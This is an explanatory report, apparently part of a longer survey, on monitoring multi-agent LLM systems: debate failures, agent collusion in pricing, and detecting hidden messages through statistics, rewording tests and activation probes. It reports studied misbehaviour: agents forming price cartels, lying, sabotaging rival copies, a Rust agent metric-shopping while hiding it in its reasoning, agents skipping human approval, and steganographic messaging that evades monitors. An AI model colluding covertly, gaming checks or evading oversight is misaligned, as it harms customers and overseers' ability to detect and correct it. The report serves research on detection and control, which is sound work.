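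All these shares are rough. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes 36.94% for failures between agents, a figure from an earlier version of the study with about 200 runs. *MAD*, the published dataset, includes only 19 runs labelled by people, and *MAESTRO* found that AI judges can disagree about why the same run failed. Messages between agents seem to cause somewhat less than a fifth of the failures in these teams.

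The teams that Cemri and colleagues studied also shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that work for different owners and keep private information, as Dana's hotel subagent and the hotel chain's agent do. Some failures happen only between such agents, while others, such as losing the shared conversation history, disappear. Whether some behavior counts as a failure also depends on who the other agent works for. An agent that withholds Dana's price limit from the rest of her team is making a mistake, but it is doing its job if it withholds the limit from the hotel chain. A monitor that couldn't identify the recipient would misjudge one of these cases.

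### Debates that settle on a wrong answer

Errors can also spread through agreement. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates, in which several agents answer a question separately and then revise their answers after reading each other's. The debates usually had three, five or seven agents and up to five rounds. The questions covered medicine, finance, ethics, general knowledge and programming. Of 7,300 debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the researchers classified the 3,211 of these that had lasted more than one round.

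In 94.9% of the failed debates, the agents failed to correct an error, and in 83.4% something went wrong in how they reached agreement. The first figure is unsurprising, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to correct itself. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative, because 91.2% of those also contained an error. Mistakes in reasoning were equally common in both groups, at 35%. But agents stuck to a wrong way of framing the question in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones, and agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. The labels for the two groups came from different prompts, and only the prompt for successful debates hid the outcome, so small differences between the groups mean little, but these two differences are large.

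Errors peaked in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers. If most agents started out wrong, the group stayed wrong about twice as often as it recovered. If a minority had the right answer at the start, it lost the argument more than twice as often as it won. The agents also reported more confidence as the debate went on, even when they were wrong. When five agents repeat an error, it looks to a later reader as if they had all confirmed it.

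A monitor that flagged every message containing a mistake would flag nearly every debate between agents, including those that would end well. It would do better to track whether the agents adopt corrections, which requires reading their messages in order.

Pitre and colleagues tried to predict three kinds of failure one round before each began. They trained a small statistical model on 304 debates, half of which had ended with the correct answer. The model used only changes in the agents' answers and stated confidence, not the text of the debates. The false alarm rates below follow from their reported results.

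| Failure predicted | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing too early | 69% | about 36% |
| Leaving a disagreement unresolved | 70% | about 53% |
| Not recovering after an agent says it doesn't know | 74% | about 4% |

Only cruder rules achieved the "very high recall" mentioned in the paper's introduction. Warning whenever the agents' answers differed would have caught 97% of early agreements, with a false alarm rate of about 94%. Only the last kind of failure was easy to predict, because an agent that says it doesn't know gives a clear signal in advance. For unresolved disagreements, the model's predictions were right 58% of the time, compared with 55% for never giving a warning.

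A monitor like this takes few resources to run and doesn't have to read anything private, but it works only when several agents answer the same question. Only one agent looked up Dana's fare, so there was no disagreement to detect. Most agent teams divide their work this way. An agent that deliberately misleads its teammates is a separate problem.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these studies are old. Cemri and colleagues used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama. Pitre and colleagues' debaters were open-weight models, some very small. Neither study shows whether the newest models pass on fewer errors.

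*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* reports that more capable models did better in every arrangement. The researchers later tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on the web browsing tasks. Independent agents running GPT-5.2 still did worse than a single agent, succeeding on 35% of tasks rather than 45%. With the two Gemini models, independent agents did slightly better than a single agent. All three models did best in a team whose agents exchanged messages, succeeding on 48% to 50% of tasks.

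Newer models do still accept each other's or their own faulty work. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied Cemri and colleagues' failure types to three of them and counted the runs in which an agent wrongly approved a faulty output:

| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Part of the gap between the columns is automatic, because in a failed run an agent has usually approved something wrong. But the gap between the models suggests that agents can get better at checking.

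Better models may not make whole runs more reliable if people also give them longer tasks. When the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, a five-step chain succeeds in 95% of runs instead of 77%. But if the chain also grows to a hundred steps, it succeeds in 37% of runs, unless the agents catch some of their own errors.

### Blaming the design

Reading messages seems to address the wrong problem if most failures come from poor design, which was the largest of Cemri and colleagues' three categories of failure. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* describes a Minecraft planning task in which a single agent needed three turns to make an object: it looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the listing of materials that everyone could already see to a second, and the only part that mattered to a third. Teams scored between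 39% and 70% lower than single agents on such tasks. A monitor could have read every message without finding anything false.

Pitre and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, letting the agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference. A company with a fixed budget might prevent more errors by giving its agents better sources, or by using fewer agents, than by monitoring what they write.

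But a design fault often shows up in a message. If the orchestrator leaves "refundable" out of the hotel instruction, that would probably count as a design failure on Cemri and colleagues' list, but a monitor could still catch it by comparing the instruction with Dana's request. *The Ineliminable Anchor* matches each of the three categories to a place to check: the task each agent receives, the handoffs between agents and the finished work. An agent's task also usually arrives as a message from another agent. So the share of failures that a monitor could catch by reading messages may be much larger than the share that messages cause.

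Redesign also has limits. Cemri and colleagues revised ChatDev, a framework in which agents play the staff of a software company, and its success rate on programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 40.6%, which means it still failed more than half the time. They also conclude that a check at the final stage is not enough.

Someone has to find the design faults before they can be fixed. Cemri and colleagues found theirs by reading records of what agents had done and written to each other. This can be done weeks later with a sample of stored messages, so it doesn't require a monitor that stops messages in real time. If Dana's employer finds that hotel instructions often lack the word "refundable", it should change the template that the orchestrator fills in. Until it does, only a check on the instruction itself will stop the next wrong booking.

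## When agents cooperate against their instructions

Agents can make accidental errors, such as reporting a wrong fare, but they can also collude, meaning they cooperate against the interests or instructions of those they work for. A monitor that looks for false statements can miss collusion, because colluding agents may be truthful with each other.

Suppose three hotels in Munich let AI agents set their room prices. On the night Dana needs a room, competition would bring the price down to €140, but all three charge €175. The agents could have reached that price openly, tacitly or secretly.

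| Collusion | How the agents reach €175 | What someone reading every message would see |
|---|---|---|
| Open | One proposes a minimum price and the others accept | The agreement, in plain words |
| Tacit | Each watches the others' listed prices and doesn't undercut them | Nothing about prices |
| Secret | They agree on a minimum price in a way that hides the agreement | Messages that look ordinary |

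Agents can collude secretly through steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text. They can also use an undeclared channel, one that nobody set up for communication. Even a complete log of their official messages would then not contain the agreement.

Price fixing is an unusual kind of collusion because the agents' owners profit from it. It goes against the owners' instructions if they told their agents to obey competition law, and against the owners' interests if a regulator fines them. Otherwise Dana's employer bears the loss, and it can't read the hotels' messages. The hotels can, but they have less reason to look for price fixing than for double bookings.

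### Anthropic's experiments

In August 2026 Anthropic published experiments with groups of Claude agents. In one, three to eight agents bought a product at the same wholesale price and competed to sell it, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. A monitor on the private channel would have caught the open collusion, but there would have been no messages to check in the second version. Anthropic did not report how far prices rose, so it is unclear whether talking made the collusion worse.

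Training seems to affect whether agents collude. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August 2026 analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that Claude also lied and formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When it left that training out for Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

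Agents can also act alike without cooperating. When 30 of Anthropic's agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their working copy of the code the same name. Other agents flooded a shared system with limited capacity by checking on their jobs 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. This was a shared mistake, since none of the agents gained from it. But a monitor that looked for agents doing the same thing at the same time would flag it as readily as an agreement to fix prices.

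Two more experiments concerned trust. In the first, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. The scouts followed a script, and one lied at a fixed rate. Their reports overlapped, so its lies would eventually contradict the others, but nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

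In the other, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups running other models in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Making agents more suspicious would help against the liar but would make these groups perform worse. Someone reading the groups' messages might also see nothing wrong, because the decisive fact may never appear in them.

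Anthropic also studied conflict between agents by having three copies of the same model each translate one shared program into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other's accounts and disguised their own code as another agent's. In 120 runs per model, Mythos 5 reached a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The agents that fought were following their instructions too stubbornly rather than colluding against them.

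In many of the truces, the agents cleaned up the damage and asked a person to decide, which is probably what their users would have wanted. Others were closer to collusion than the fighting was. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest between the translated programs, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. The agent working in the language Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". It wrote this in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, so someone who read only the messages would have seen a fair proposal.

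### High prices without messages

In the best-known experiment on tacit collusion, the agents could not write to each other. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes how two GPT-4 agents sold competing products for 300 rounds. After each round, an agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention cooperation or reveal that the competitor was an AI.

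Each product cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing only its own price, was 1.47. A monopolist that owned both sellers would have charged 1.92. The agents charged more than the competitive price under both versions of the instructions. With the version that repeated that profit came first, profits came close to the monopoly level. With the version that included the point that a lower price usually sells more, prices averaged 1.69. Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-first version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and prices averaged 1.79.

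The notes the agents kept from round to round give some idea of why prices stayed high. Of the 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Its price rose by about 0.04 on average. The agents also tended to follow their competitor's price changes, both up and down. A seller gains little by cutting its price first if the other seller then cuts too.

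A monitor that read all these notes would find price wars mentioned in about one sentence in 400. Even those mentions would be little proof of collusion, because a seller can want to avoid a price war without having agreed to anything with its competitor. Asking the model doesn't help either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not, but several honest merchants could get the same answer and still end up overcharging their customers.

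Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested whether reading the agents' reasoning would reveal collusion. They ran nine models in the same kind of market and scored profits on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly). With two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 and GPT-5 scored 0.56. With three, Claude scored 0.36 and GPT-5 scored 0.27. On this scale, Fish and colleagues' GPT-5.2 agents reached about 0.43. Most of the smaller open models scored below zero because they undercut each other too far.

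Lee and Park then compared the influences each agent described in its reasoning with those that showed in its prices. GPT-5's reasoning matched its behaviour best, yet its prices stayed high. A regulator who investigated only agents with misleading reasoning would therefore have passed over GPT-5. But the claim in the paper's subtitle that monitoring the chain of thought "cannot detect collusion" is too strong. The Claude models wrote that they intended to cooperate and then did so, and Lee and Park accept that a regulator could have seen this from the reasoning alone.

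Tacit collusion also breaks down easily. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how far prices rose above the competitive level when the sellers differed or there were more of them. The agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, and "patient" agents were instructed to give weight to future profits.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
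| One patient agent and one that ignores the future | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Adding a third seller raised prices, so adding competitors lowers prices only once there are enough of them. Mixing models of different sizes didn't help either, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices, which stayed 21% above the competitive level.

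The way a company sets up its agent also affects pricing. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that agents kept prices high when they saw the full list of past prices and set a new price every round. Agents that received a summary and chose a range of prices for the next 25 rounds drifted towards the competitive price. An auditor who checked only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

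### Watching prices instead of messages

Tacit collusion leaves no agreement for a monitor to read, but it raises prices, just as open and secret collusion do. If the Munich hotels charge €175 instead of €140, the €35 difference is there however their agents arrived at it. Keppo and colleagues add that high prices harm customers whatever reasoning produced them, and that nobody can yet reliably trace that reasoning inside a model.

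Keppo and colleagues cite some evidence from real markets, a study by Assad and colleagues of older pricing software at German petrol stations. Profit margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the software. Researchers could see this pattern in the margins without any record of the programs' reasoning.

The hard part is knowing what the price should have been. Fish and colleagues could calculate that price, 1.47, because they had written the equation for customer demand, but nobody has such an equation for hotel rooms in Munich. A price of €175 might only mean that there is a trade fair. Better signs of cooperation would be that prices stay up when costs fall, or drop sharply when a new hotel opens. Checking for these requires prices from all the hotels over a long period, which a booking platform or a regulator could get. Dana's employer sees only the offers its agent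 receives. Price data also may not show which agent is responsible, and Dana will have paid before a pattern emerges.

Outcomes other than prices are also worth watching. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which agents running separate firms divided up several product markets without writing to each other. It also cites work by Affonso (2026) on platforms and sellers that separately learn to exploit the same biases in customers' shopping agents. A monitor could detect the first by tracking which firms sell in which markets. Dana's employer could detect the second by comparing the room its agent booked with the others on offer.

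### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

Anderson argues that a group of safe agents often isn't safe, which would mean that checking each agent separately isn't enough. A group can lack a property that all its members have, such as willingness to be shut down, and it can have abilities that none of them has alone.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. Ten were consulting jobs based on real US enforcement cases. One of these was to raise a regional bank's profits, based on a lender that had done so through discriminatory loans. The teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics. For a plan to sell painkillers, single agents running Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 5.16 out of 7 on ethics, while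 teams averaged 3.42. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about 22% of the overall gap.

Each agent in a team worked on a narrow part of the job and tended to lose sight of the ethical limits on the whole job. If one refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. A monitor that read the emails one at a time might find nothing objectionable, but a record of who wrote to whom would show that emails to the refusing agent had stopped. The harmful advice also ended up in the consulting proposal, which was written for people to read, so a monitor might catch it by checking the proposal alone. Shen and colleagues chose tasks that would bring out this tension and don't claim that every model shows the gap.

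*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument. In its model, an agent can act, ask a person for approval first, or switch itself off. The agent's estimate of how much good its action would do has an average μ and a standard deviation σ. β measures how erratic the person's decisions are. The agent asks for approval when μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β, so it is more willing to ask when it is less certain or when the person is more reliable.

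Suppose Dana's flight and hotel subagents each estimate the value of their own booking at μ = 1, with σ = 2 and β = 1. The upper limit is 2, so either one would ask for approval if it were working alone. But having both a flight and a room makes the trip possible, which adds 3. If the flight subagent expects the hotel subagent to book without asking, its own booking is worth 4. This is above the limit, so it books without asking too. The same holds for the hotel subagent. A test of either one alone would have found that it asks for approval.

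Agrawal and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the values of the two actions add up, with no bonus for doing both. In the example, a more reliable reviewer would also solve the problem, since at β = 0.4 the limit rises to 5 and both subagents would ask. Real agents don't calculate this way, so the proof shows that a group can behave worse than its members, but not how often it does.

Anderson also warns that copies of one model tend to fail together, and so recommends monitors from a different family of models. In the 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents gave their peers' actions as a reason to continue. Anderson's claim that groups of rogue agents will tend towards more ambitious goals has less support. The agents in that attack were only trying to get the answers to a test, and Anderson cites work by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found the spread of bad ideas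 between agents easy to prevent for now.

These results are a good reason to test groups of agents as well as single agents, which AI companies rarely do. According to Anderson, Vending-Bench Arena is the only multi-agent test in the safety documents that companies publish with new models, apart from some basic tests for Claude Opus 5. The results are a weaker reason to read every message between agents, because some of the harm that groups do is visible in the finished work.

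### When cooperation is the purpose

Most cooperation between agents is what their owners want. Anthropic gave 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 using about a quarter as many tokens. Roughly half of the 266 were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search, and in the code that both groups searched, they used a similar number of tokens per flaw. But only 12 flaws were found by both groups, so the cooperating agents found many that the separate agents missed.

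Too little cooperation can be the bigger problem. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, teams of 80 agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code, respectively, but finished few of them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and finished their work.

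A monitor that treated all coordination as suspicious would flag the search for security flaws and the truces that ended the sabotage. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) points out that heavy penalties could also make agents too cautious to cooperate when they should. The wording of a message often doesn't show whether the coordination is harmful. "You take the first one and I'll take the second" is a sensible way for two subagents to divide up a search, but it is bid rigging between agents representing rival bidders in an auction.

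To tell these apart, a monitor has to know whom each agent works for and whether the agents are supposed to act independently. The hotels' agents are supposed to act independently because the hotels compete. An agent that reviews another agent's work is too, even if the same company owns both. Messages between such agents deserve more suspicion than messages between Dana's two subagents, which have to coordinate to do their job.

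### What cartel enforcement offers

Competition authorities use leniency, among other tools, against companies that collude. The first cartel member to confess escapes punishment. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for fixing prices. MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

Idowu and colleagues describe a version of leniency for pricing agents, proposed by Banerjee in 2023. The first agent to cut its price gets a guaranteed income, but only if the others punish it by cutting theirs. In theory, every agent then hurries to cut first, prices fall and nobody has to pay the guarantee. But agents might file false reports about competitors, and the threat of later punishment does little to deter an agent that its owner can reset or replace. Agents that collude tacitly may also have nothing to confess. Leniency probably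 works better on the owners, who can be fined and who may have a log of open collusion to hand over.

Screens look for suspicious patterns in prices or bids, such as companies taking turns to win contracts. Regulators routinely use them in electricity markets, and authorities that award public contracts increasingly do too. A screen only picks out cases for a detailed audit. Idowu and colleagues suggest auditing some agents at random too, so that they can't learn to behave well only when an audit is likely. An auditor could also rerun the agents without their messages, as Anthropic did in its pricing game. If prices stay high, blocking the messages won't solve the problem.

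Authorities can also change the market itself. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut the agreed price without the others noticing in time to respond. The European Commission stopped container shipping lines from announcing price increases they weren't committed to, because the announcements could serve as signals. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that limiting agents' access to competitors' past prices could work similarly. But if hotels also hid their current prices, Dana's agent would find it harder to compare them.

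Most of these methods don't require anyone to read agents' messages as they are sent. An audit does need the messages afterwards, because they can show whether the agents agreed on a price or only watched each other. A screen may need months of prices before a pattern stands out, so companies would have to keep their agents' messages at least that long.

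## Hidden messages in ordinary text

Stored messages can reveal that agents agreed on a price, but can't rule it out. Suppose one Munich hotel's agent tells another hotel's agent that the trade fair will make for a busy week. This may be small talk, or the agents may share a convention under which it means "stay at €175". An auditor who doesn't know the convention can't tell which it is, however carefully they read the message.

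A hidden message as short as a yes or no can tell a competitor whether to hold its price or cut it. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments have shown models can hide information in natural-sounding text, usually because researchers told them to but sometimes because their training happened to reward it.

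### Texts with and without a secret

A monitor that can't decode a hidden message can still look for statistical traces of it. In *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, Cachin (2000) treats this as a choice between two hypotheses, that the text is ordinary or that it contains a secret. Each hypothesis has its own distribution, meaning how often each possible text would occur if that hypothesis were true. The more closely the two distributions match, the harder the secret is to detect.

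Cachin measures the mismatch by relative entropy. If P(x) is how often a text x occurs without a secret and Q(x) is how often it occurs with one, the relative entropy is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x)).

To calculate the relative entropy, you divide each possible text's probability without a secret by its probability with one, and take the logarithm. You then average these logarithms, weighting each text by how often it occurs among ordinary texts. The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography* (2025) calls hiding "ε-secure" if the relative entropy is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

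Suppose a hotel agent's messages vary only in whether they mention breakfast. If half of its ordinary messages mention it and 60% of its messages with a secret do, the relative entropy is ½ log₂(0.5/0.6) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.4), or about 0.03 bits. The last column of the table shows how many messages from one agent a monitor would need to reach 80% recall with a 1% false alarm rate.

| Messages with a secret that mention breakfast | Relative entropy | Messages needed |
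|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.74 bits | About 14 |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | About 250 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

If an agent mentions breakfast in 60% of messages with a secret and 50% of harmless ones, a single message is almost worthless as evidence. A monitor that flagged every mention would miss 40% of the messages with a secret and flag half of the harmless ones. If the rate were 50% for both, mentions of breakfast would not help the monitor tell them apart, however many messages it read.

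*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proves that perfect security is possible for a large class of simple text sources. Denamganaï (2026) writes in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* that language models have also made it practical to hide messages undetectably, though the sender and receiver must always share something the monitor lacks, such as a key or a convention.

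Real messages vary in many ways, and nobody knows exactly how often a hotel's agent would mention breakfast in the week of a trade fair. This makes it harder for a monitor to notice a change and for the agents to be sure there isn't one. *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography* also warns that relative entropy alone doesn't capture the full complexity of natural language.

### What normal-looking messages prove

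Dana's employer usually can't use these statistics to prove even that its hotel subagent isn't giving away private facts. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) show in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* that messages that look exactly as they should usually don't prove this.

Suppose half of the company's travellers have a high price limit and half have a low one, and the subagent asks about breakfast in half of its messages. The table compares a subagent that asks at random with one that asks only when the traveller's limit is high.

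| Share of messages that ask about breakfast | Asks at random | Asks only if the limit is high |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers with a high limit | 50% | 100% |
| Travellers with a low limit | 50% | 0% |
| All travellers | 50% | 50% |

A monitor that reads only the messages sees the bottom row, which is the same for both subagents. But the second subagent reveals the price limit to anyone who knows what to look for, while the first reveals nothing. Reading more messages doesn't help, because the monitor doesn't know how each message relates to the private facts behind it.

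If the messages for each task have the same distribution as an honest sender's, the receiving agent will make the decisions it would have made with an honest sender. Matching statistics can therefore certify that the job is being done properly, but they determine how much the messages reveal about private facts only if, for every task, the sender has no choice about what to write or no private facts left to reveal.

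Pandey and colleagues tested this with a small language model that read made-up incident reports and sent each to one of 16 destinations. Each report also contained a private yes-or-no fact that didn't affect the destination. They altered the sender so that its messages carried this fact. A reader who knew the code could recover the fact in all 8,192 test rounds. The altered sender still chose the right destination 98.6% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the version that didn't hide the fact.

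They scored monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Monitors that looked at the structure, wording or predictability of single messages scored between 0.49 and 0.50. A monitor given the sender's exact method scored 0.65 on single messages and 0.97 on batches of 16. But the same monitor scored only 0.54 on batches from another sender, which stayed closer to the statistics of honest messages and still conveyed the fact in 97.7% of rounds.

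Monitors did better with extra access. One that had both the code and a trusted record of the private fact behind each message detected both senders perfectly from batches of 16. Dana's employer could keep such a record for its own subagents, since it knows what they know, but not for the hotel chain's agent. The employer also wouldn't normally have the code. Even a monitor with complete records can miss hidden messages if the sender and receiver share a fresh secret key for each message.

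Restricting what the agent could send worked better. Pandey and colleagues had a program replace each message with a standard form that gave only the destination. The receiver made the same decisions as before, but the code now recovered the private fact 49.95% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. They also proved that, at the sender's error rate of 1.4%, no reader could do better than 51.4%, even with a secret key. The sender could still leak facts by choosing wrong destinations, but then it would do its job visibly worse.

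A booking form with fields for the dates, the room type and whether the room must be refundable would work in much the same way. It would also stop the orchestrator from leaving out "refundable" by accident. But a form is no use where agents need free text, as they may when negotiating a group rate.

The honest sender also leaked administrative details from the reports. It had been told not to mention any of them, but 18.8% of its messages openly stated at least one. An ordinary filter would have caught many of those messages.

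### Testing how the recipient reacts

A hidden message is useful only if another agent acts on it, so an auditor can test for that reaction. In October 2026 Denamganaï proposed rewording a message without changing its meaning and checking which agents react. The rewording should change the behavior of agents that read a code in the wording, but not of those that read only the meaning.

The auditor takes the record of everything the suspected partner had received when it acted, replaces the other agent's message with the reworded version, and reruns the partner several times. The auditor then puts an outsider in the partner's place, a fresh copy of the same model with the same role and public history but without the partner's private instructions and notes. For each, the auditor measures how far the rewording shifts its actions, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. The test result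 is the partner's shift minus the outsider's.

Suppose the second Munich hotel's agent cuts its price in 1 of 10 runs with the original remark about the trade fair and in 7 of 10 with the reworded one, a shift of 0.6. If the outsider cuts its price in 2 of 10 runs with either wording, its shift is 0, and the gap between the two shifts is 0.6. The hotel's agent was reacting to something in the wording that the outsider couldn't detect.

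Denamganaï tried this in simulated markets with three sellers and three buyers. Two of the sellers had instructions that tied their bonus to their combined profit, except in the markets without collusion. An AI monitor read all the sellers' messages and judged whether any of them were colluding.

| Market | Gap between partner and outsider | Markets the monitor flagged, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | 9 |
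| Joint bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 | 10 |
| Joint bonus, seller states its plan openly | −0.10 | 10 |
| Joint bonus and a hidden code | 0.59 | 6 |
| Hidden code and an openly stated plan | 0.48 to 0.53 | 9 |

The gap was large when there was a code and close to zero otherwise. The monitor flagged nearly every market, but it flagged fewer markets with only a code than markets with no collusion. Some of its flags in the first row may be correct, because sellers there openly discussed minimum prices although nobody had told them to collude. But it never identified the two sellers that shared the code. When it read only the messages of the seller that sent the code, it flagged none of the 50 markets.

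The test can't detect collusion that works through shared incentives alone, as the second row shows. It also misses codes that depend on what a message is about, because rewording keeps the subject the same. If every copy of a model picked up the same convention in training, the outsider would know it too and the gap would shrink. Denamganaï also assumes that the agents don't expect the test. The results come from one model in one kind of market. The seller's coded messages came from a script, so the results show that the test can detect a code but not that agents would invent one.

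An auditor needs complete records of what the agents received and has to be able to rerun the agents, but doesn't need to see inside the models or know the code. In the later markets, each message that Denamganaï tested took 46 reruns, so it would be practical to test a small sample of messages but not all of them. The hotels could each run the test on their own agents, and a regulator could require them to, but Dana's employer couldn't run it on the hotels' agents.

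### Reading the agents' internal states

Rose and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, instead examine the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They use a simple classifier called a probe to score each agent by how much its activations resemble those of a colluding agent. They then combine the agents' scores, for example by taking the highest one or by comparing the two highest with the rest. Another of their five methods compares the agents' activations with each other directly, without using scores.

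The researchers trained the probes on 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents chose between two options. Each scenario ran once with honest agents and once with a secret subgroup that pushed for the worse option. They then tested the probes, without retraining, on 72 runs of other tasks, such as reviewing sabotaged code or manipulating a share price, and on 40 games of blackjack. In half of the blackjack games, an agent that counted cards secretly told a teammate when to bet more, using a code that each pair made up and hid in ordinary table talk.

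On blackjack, the best detection method for each of four open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, had an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00, where 1.00 is perfect. AI monitors that read the table talk did much worse. According to the University of Oxford's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game when told to look for suspicious behaviour. A Claude Sonnet model given examples from the probes' training data caught 11 of the 20 colluding games.

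The other tasks were harder. With one model, Llama 3.1 70B, the best method caught only 38% of colluding runs at a false alarm rate of 1%. On blackjack it caught all of them at that rate, but there were only 20 honest games, so a single false alarm would have made the rate 5%. The best method also varied between models and tasks, and a company wouldn't know in advance which one to use.

The researchers' tests of the probes also had a problem, because every colluding agent had instructions to collude and no honest agent did. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) ran 2,500 committee discussions that included agents who received the same instructions and refused. The Oxford probe didn't distinguish these agents from the colluders, with an AUROC of 0.46. A probe that Mohsin and Rahman trained on examples that included refusers separated the two groups perfectly, but its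 score fell to 0.61 once they removed the instructions from the model's input. The probes had mostly detected the instructions to collude rather than an agent's decision to follow them.

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe on agents that had all received the same instructions and had chosen whether to follow them. This probe detected the decision itself, but it caught only 45% of attempts at a false alarm rate of 1%. Probes that detect instructions are still useful when the company can't see the instructions, for instance because an attacker slipped them into a document the agent read.

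Collusion is even harder to detect when nobody has told the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues ran 480 rounds in which two agents had to approve or reject each other's work without enough information to check it. The researchers counted at least one agent as colluding in 229 rounds. Three of the five detection methods were no better than guessing, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. A monitor would have learned little from the agents' written justifications, since only 2 of the 229 mentioned an understanding between the agents. But the researchers acknowledge that the agents may have judged badly rather than colluded.

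The Oxford group modelled this experiment on an earlier one, in whose records agents had colluded openly. On those records, Mohsin and Rahman found that a simple classifier based on the words in the messages scored 0.89, while their probe scored 0.50. So reading messages can work better than using a probe when agents don't hide anything.

### How much the messages gave away

When a monitor that reads messages performs poorly, the monitor may be bad or there may be little to find. To tell which, Mohsin and Rahman labelled the option each committee member argued for in each round. They trained a classifier on these labels, which gave it a complete account of everyone's public position. The classifier caught 5% of collusion attempts at a false alarm rate of 1%.

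In 57% of attempts, none of the colluders argued publicly for their chosen option before the vote. These silent attempts usually failed and made up only 19% of successful attempts. Still, a better monitor would not have found much more in the public positions, because the colluders made their arrangements in a private channel that the monitor couldn't read.

Mohsin and Rahman found that a rule flagging any committee with a vote for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.99 after the vote without reading any messages, but could detect nothing before it. A detector that does well in tests may therefore only be recognising harm that has already happened.

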